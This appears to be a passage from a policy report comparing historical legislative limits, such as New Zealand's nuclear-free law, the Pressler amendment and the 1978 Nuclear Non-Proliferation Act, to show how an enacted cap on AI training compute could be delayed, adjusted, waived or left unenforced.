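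### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, so a single vote can decide whether a bill passes. In June 1984 Prebble, then in opposition, brought his third anti-nuclear bill, which would have kept nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's waters. The governing National Party had a majority of two, and one of its members, Marilyn Waring, supported the bill. The bill still lost by 40 to 39, because two former Labour members voted with the government.

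Waring left her party's caucus two days later. Herbert's *P.M. calls for snap election after caucus defection* reported that the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, announced an election for 14 July after a late-night meeting. NZHistory's *Trades Hall bombing* points out that Waring never said she would oppose the government on confidence or funding, and that Muldoon hoped to surprise his opponents. His party lost heavily. The economy mattered to voters at least as much as nuclear ships did, so the bill helps explain the election's timing better than its result.

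The new Labour government had promised to make the country nuclear-free, and in early 1985 it refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan, but it was slower to legislate. That August Garry Knapp, from a small opposition party, threatened to reintroduce Prebble's old bill unless ministers produced one within 30 days, according to PA's *Threat to introduce nuclear bill again*. Prebble was by then transport minister. The government introduced its bill in December, and Parliament passed it in June 1987, after the United States had suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand. Later governments, including National ones, kept the law.

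### Four conditions for success

The table scores each case on four conditions. "Helped" means that the condition favoured the legislators, and "hurt" that it worked against them.

| Case | Executive attitude | Domestic industry at stake | Ease of detection | Need for other states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US freeze, 1982–83 | Hurt: president opposed | Hurt: large weapons contracts | Mixed: missiles visible, factories less so | Hurt: Soviet consent | Opinion of one chamber |
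| Bundestag motion, 2010 | Helped: ministers agreed | Helped: very little | Helped: bombs at one known base | Hurt: NATO allies | Opinion |
| Dutch motions, 2015–16 | Hurt: ministers reluctant | Helped: very little | Hurt: no agreed way to verify | Hurt: NATO allies | Opinion and a place at the talks |
| Test-ban resolution, 1963 | Helped: president negotiating | Helped: underground tests continued | Helped: no inspectors needed | Mixed: Soviet consent, soon given | Support for a treaty |
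| Non-proliferation resolution, 1966 | Helped: president negotiating | Mixed: reactor exporters faced new rules | Mixed: inspectors needed | Mixed: many consents, mostly given | Support for a treaty |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | Mixed: "no objection" | Helped: contractors gained work | Helped: owners cooperated | Mixed: consent offered in advance | Programme |
| Belgian mine ban, 1995 | Mixed: defence minister had reservations | Helped: production had ended | Helped: army held the stock | Helped: none | Ban |
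| Belgian cluster ban, 2006 | Mixed: coalition wavered | Mixed: one small firm | Helped: one known producer | Helped: none | Ban with exemptions |
| New Zealand, 1984–87 | Hurt, then helped after the election | Helped: no nuclear industry | Mixed: US would not say which ships were armed | Helped: none, but an ally retaliated | Ban |
| AI limit in the US | Hurt: president opposed | Hurt: very large | Mixed | Hurt: a worldwide limit needs China | None yet |
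| AI limit in Britain | Mixed: ministers want an agreement, not a ban | Mixed: smaller, but courted by ministers | Mixed | Hurt: leading developers are abroad | None yet |

Because these nine cases were chosen for their known outcomes, they cannot show which condition matters most. But none of the national bans needed a foreign government's consent, and none of the successes took much away from a large domestic industry. Executive opposition is a less certain barrier. Congress halted nuclear tests in 1992 against the president's wishes, though Russia had already stopped testing.

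An American ban on superintelligence is in a worse position than the nuclear freeze was in 1983, because the industry is much larger and no House majority has endorsed even the idea. Britain's position is closer to Germany's in 2010, because ministers share part of the campaigners' aim but depend on an ally that does not. British MPs could also copy Pastore by endorsing Andy Burnham's proposed international agreement in a Commons vote before the Manchester summit. This would show other governments that he could probably get the agreement through Parliament. The vote would help only the agreement Burnham wants, which so far does not include a limit on training.

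A country with no leading AI developer could pass a ban as easily as Belgium banned mines, but the ban would apply to almost nobody. The Mine Ban Treaty does some good without the United States, Russia or China, because each army that gives up mines leaves fewer in the ground. If the danger of superintelligence comes from the first system anyone builds, an AI treaty without the two countries that have most of the leading developers would do much less. It might still slow those developers if its members refused to sell them chips or chipmaking equipment.

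AI may be easier to limit than weapons in some respects. When Belgium voted on cluster munitions, about 85 companies in 34 countries were making them, according to JURIST's *Belgium first country to ban cluster bombs* (2006). Only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful AI models, and they depend on advanced chips from even fewer manufacturers. A large data centre is also easier to find than a crate of mines, though not necessarily easier to inspect.

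A limit on AI would also protect different people. Belgian members voted mainly to protect civilians in countries such as Cambodia, whereas supporters of an AI ban can warn their own voters that they are in danger. Arms manufacturers seldom ask for rules, but some AI companies have asked for ones milder than a ban.

No army has superintelligence to give up. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, and had no stockpiles or established tactics to defend. A ban on superintelligence would have the same advantage only if its definition excluded today's AI systems. The "precursor" clause in the Sanders–Casar bill extends beyond superintelligence, and companies would have more customers and income to defend as they added more of the characteristics it covers to products they already sell.

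## Making an enacted limit take effect

Section 192 of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 would let members of the armed forces take claims such as unfair dismissal to an employment tribunal. In 2022, 26 years after Parliament passed the Act, the main version of that section was still not in force because no minister had set a date for it to take effect.

A limit on AI could end up in the same position. After a legislature passes it, the limit may still need a starting date, detailed regulations, a regulator with staff and money, and somebody willing to enforce it. It may also have to survive a court challenge. Ministers or the president can hold it back at most of these points without asking the legislature to reverse its decision.

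### A minister's duty to start a law

An Act of Parliament takes effect on the day of Royal Assent unless its text says otherwise. Many Acts leave the date to a minister, who makes a **commencement order** when the staff and rules are ready.

The leading case on this power concerns payments to victims of violent crime. In 1988 Parliament put a compensation scheme into law, to start on a day the home secretary would choose. Five years later the government announced that it would never start the scheme and would instead use its own authority to set up a different one, which it expected to halve the annual cost by 2000. Trade unions whose members were at high risk of injury from violent crime sued.

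In *ex parte Fire Brigades Union* (1995), the House of Lords, then also Britain's highest court, held that no court could order a minister to bring a law into force, because circumstances might have changed since Parliament passed it. But it held by three to two that the home secretary had to keep the question under review, so he could not rule out the enacted scheme for good and introduce a rival. Ministers then took their cheaper scheme to Parliament, which approved it that year.

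The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, tried to use this ruling to challenge the defence secretary's decision, made around January 2021, not to start section 192 for the time being. The High Court upheld the decision in May 2022. Lewis (2022), in *The justiciability of legislative commencement decisions*, explains that judges will rarely intervene unless the minister's choice was irrational, since that choice involves many practical and political judgements. A minister who occasionally reconsidered whether to start an AI ban, and always found a reason to wait, would probably win too.

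Parliament can prevent this by fixing the start in the Act itself, as ControlAI's draft does.

Even a short delay before a limit takes effect could matter for AI, because a company that finished a training run between the law's passage and its starting date could keep the result. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Other states could not be sure that a developer had deleted every copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI development, but the point applies to any cap.

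### Regulations, money and enforcement

Some duties, such as the precautions in ControlAI's draft, have no content until ministers write regulations. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them. If a minister writes none, Parliament has nothing to vote on.

A regulator also needs people to enforce the law. The US Federal Election Commission cannot decide enforcement cases with fewer than four members. Its membership fell to three at the end of August 2019, and it lacked a quorum for most of the next 15 months, though election law had not changed. The AI regulator that a Commons committee proposed in November could be just as ineffective if ministers gave it powers but no budget.

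A president can also decline to enforce a law. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores that carried TikTok would face large fines. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, and the ban took effect two days later. On 20 January Donald Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He repeated the order several times, until a group of mostly non-Chinese investors took over the business in January 2026. App stores carried TikTok for most of that time without paying a fine.

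British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash regulations that go beyond the powers it gives. American judges can strike down both statutes and regulations. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A cap on AI training would very likely count as such a decision, so Congress would have to say plainly that an agency could set one.

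### Two ways to write a compute cap

A legislature could set the limit in the statute itself, for example by forbidding anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁵ operations. Or it could forbid training above whatever level a minister or agency sets.

When the law itself sets the number, a company can check its plans against it from the first day. No minister can postpone the cap by failing to choose a figure, or weaken it by choosing a high one. Anyone who wants the cap raised has to persuade a majority of the legislature. The argument for letting an agency choose the number is that training methods improve, and legislatures are slow to amend laws.

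*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

*An illustration.* Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ operations takes effect in January 2027, and a capability that legislators want to prevent then needs 10²⁶.

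| January | Operations the capability needs | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10²⁶ | 10 times the cap |
| 2028 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 times |
| 2029 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times |
| 2030 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | About half |

Developers could lawfully build it from spring 2029. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which would put the date between spring 2028 and December 2030. Other estimates vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, while Barnett cites figures from threefold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, the cap would last less than seven months.

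The cap might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once a law stopped runs from growing. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) finds that half of 36 innovations used in two large models would still have been possible under a cap as low as the computing used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Both findings could be right, since half the innovations may account for much less than half the gain. Even if the cap slowed progress, a limit set in 2027 would eventually need to be lowered.

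Experts also disagree about where to set the initial limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that specify a prohibited level, and those levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the rate in the illustration, that thousandfold difference equals about seven years of progress.

A minister who can lower an adjustable cap can usually raise it too, perhaps to attract an investor. A cap that keeps falling also affects more and more ordinary work. To keep the tenfold margin in the illustration, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 5 × 10²³ by January 2030, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

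Drafters can combine the two approaches. The EU's AI Act gives developers extra duties above 10²⁵ operations. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, the European Commission can update that figure without a new law, though MEPs or national ministers can object. The Sanders–Casar bill also starts with a figure and lets an official adjust it. A stricter version would let the regulator lower a cap on its own but require a vote to raise it. If the regulator did nothing, the original cap would remain. Developers could fairly ask for a right of appeal, because a regulator could use this power to stop harmless research.

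Both kinds of cap depend on developers reporting accurate figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing compute rule had an independent technical way to check those figures.

### The Pressler amendment

American law on the spread of nuclear weapons shows how presidents use the choices legislators leave them. The Pressler amendment, enacted in 1985, barred aid and military sales to Pakistan unless the president certified in writing each fiscal year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. If he did nothing, the aid stopped. The current text, *22 USC 2375*, covers only military aid and equipment.

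Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the determination every year until 1990. Reagan's *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986) makes both findings in one sentence and gives no evidence. Bush's 1989 memorandum of the same title does the same. Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan until February 1989, and the United States was sending weapons to Afghan rebels through Pakistan, so neither president wanted to cut off the aid.

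The Pressler amendment's wording made it easier for the president to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, because Pakistan could enrich uranium and make bomb parts without "possessing" one. In 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee adopted a stricter test, which would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a device. The committee replaced that test with the Pressler amendment's within a week, after the administration objected.

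In January 1988 Reagan formally found that Pakistan had meant to use certain material or equipment to make a nuclear device, according to the White House's *Determination Pursuant to Section 670(a) and Section 620E(d)*. That finding triggered a different sanction, which he waived using a clause in the law. He also kept certifying that Pakistan possessed no device, and the two statements did not legally conflict.

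In March 1990 Bush waived another nuclear sanction in the national interest, as his *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1990) records. But the Pressler amendment had no waiver, and that October he did not make the certification it required. American intelligence on Pakistan's programme had worsened during the year. Cutting off aid also had fewer drawbacks for him now that the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

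Most aid and arms sales then stopped. Pressler (1995) told the Senate that Pakistan was still waiting for 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered. But the executive kept some room to interpret the amendment. In 1992 a State Department lawyer defended the department's view that it did not cover arms that companies sold commercially (Matheson, *State Dept. Legal Adviser Explains Pressler Amendment*, 1992). Congress relaxed the restrictions in 1996.

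Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That October, Congress let the president waive several nuclear sanctions, including the Pressler amendment, for a year. Congress later made this waiver power indefinite, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. George W. Bush used it in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

The amendment eventually bound a president, mainly because he had no waiver. But that took five years, and Pakistan built its weapons anyway. An AI law could use the same default by forbidding training above a cap unless the president certified each year that safeguards worked. A president who wanted the training to continue could certify that just as readily, unless the law set a stricter test or had someone else make the judgement.

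### Nuclear exports and the president's exceptions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 did give the judgement to somebody else, at least at first. It took effect on enactment, on 10 March (U.S. Code, 2014). It could start so quickly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency that already licensed nuclear exports, had the staff to apply it.

Countries buying American nuclear fuel had to accept international inspections of it and promise not to use it in explosives. They also needed American consent to reprocess it or pass it on. After a grace period of 18 months to two years, the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* also required countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to open all their peaceful nuclear sites to inspection, including those with no American material.

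The Act also let the president waive the condition on full inspections. If the commission would not license an export, he could order it himself after finding that a refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger American security. Congress could overrule him within 60 days of session by a vote of both chambers, which he could not veto.

India refused full inspections. In May 1980 the commission declined to license two shipments of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors because it concluded that the grace period did not cover them. The Justice Department was asked whether the inspection condition limited the president's power to order the exports anyway. President Carter ordered the exports in June. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate refused by 48 to 46, and the sale went ahead.

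The Supreme Court later weakened Congress's power under this arrangement by holding, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by votes that bypass the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a resolution that the president could veto. A president's exception to an AI cap would have the same protection, so it would normally stand unless two-thirds of each chamber voted against it.

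The Act still had some influence. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified*, the GAO, Congress's auditor, judged the Act's short-term effect limited but called it a long-term agenda. In 1992 the other main nuclear suppliers made full inspections a condition of their own exports. In 2006 Congress let the president exempt India, subject to the reports and conditions in *22 USC 8003*.

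### Checking whether a limit is in force

The checklist below applies to any enacted limit and uses the 1978 Act, as it stood in June 1980, as an example. A limit can be in force before anyone has broken it, so the lack of a first case does not prove that the limit has no effect. But the TikTok law had a date, a penalty and the Supreme Court's approval, and only its enforcement record showed that companies could ignore it.

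| Check | What to find out | The 1978 Act in June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Has the limit started, or must somebody still choose a day? | Started in March 1978; grace period over by March 1980 |
| Threshold | What figure or test applies now, and who can change it? | Inspection of all peaceful nuclear sites; Congress could change it |
| Responsible body | Who applies it, and are the posts filled? | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, already at work |
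| Budget | Does that body have money and staff this year? | Yes, as an existing agency |
| Waiver | Who can set the limit aside, and who can overrule them? | The president; both chambers together could overrule him |
| Penalty | What happens to someone who breaks it? | Exporting without a licence was a crime |
| First enforcement | Has anyone been stopped or punished, and did the decision stand? | The commission refused fuel for Tarapur; Carter overruled it |
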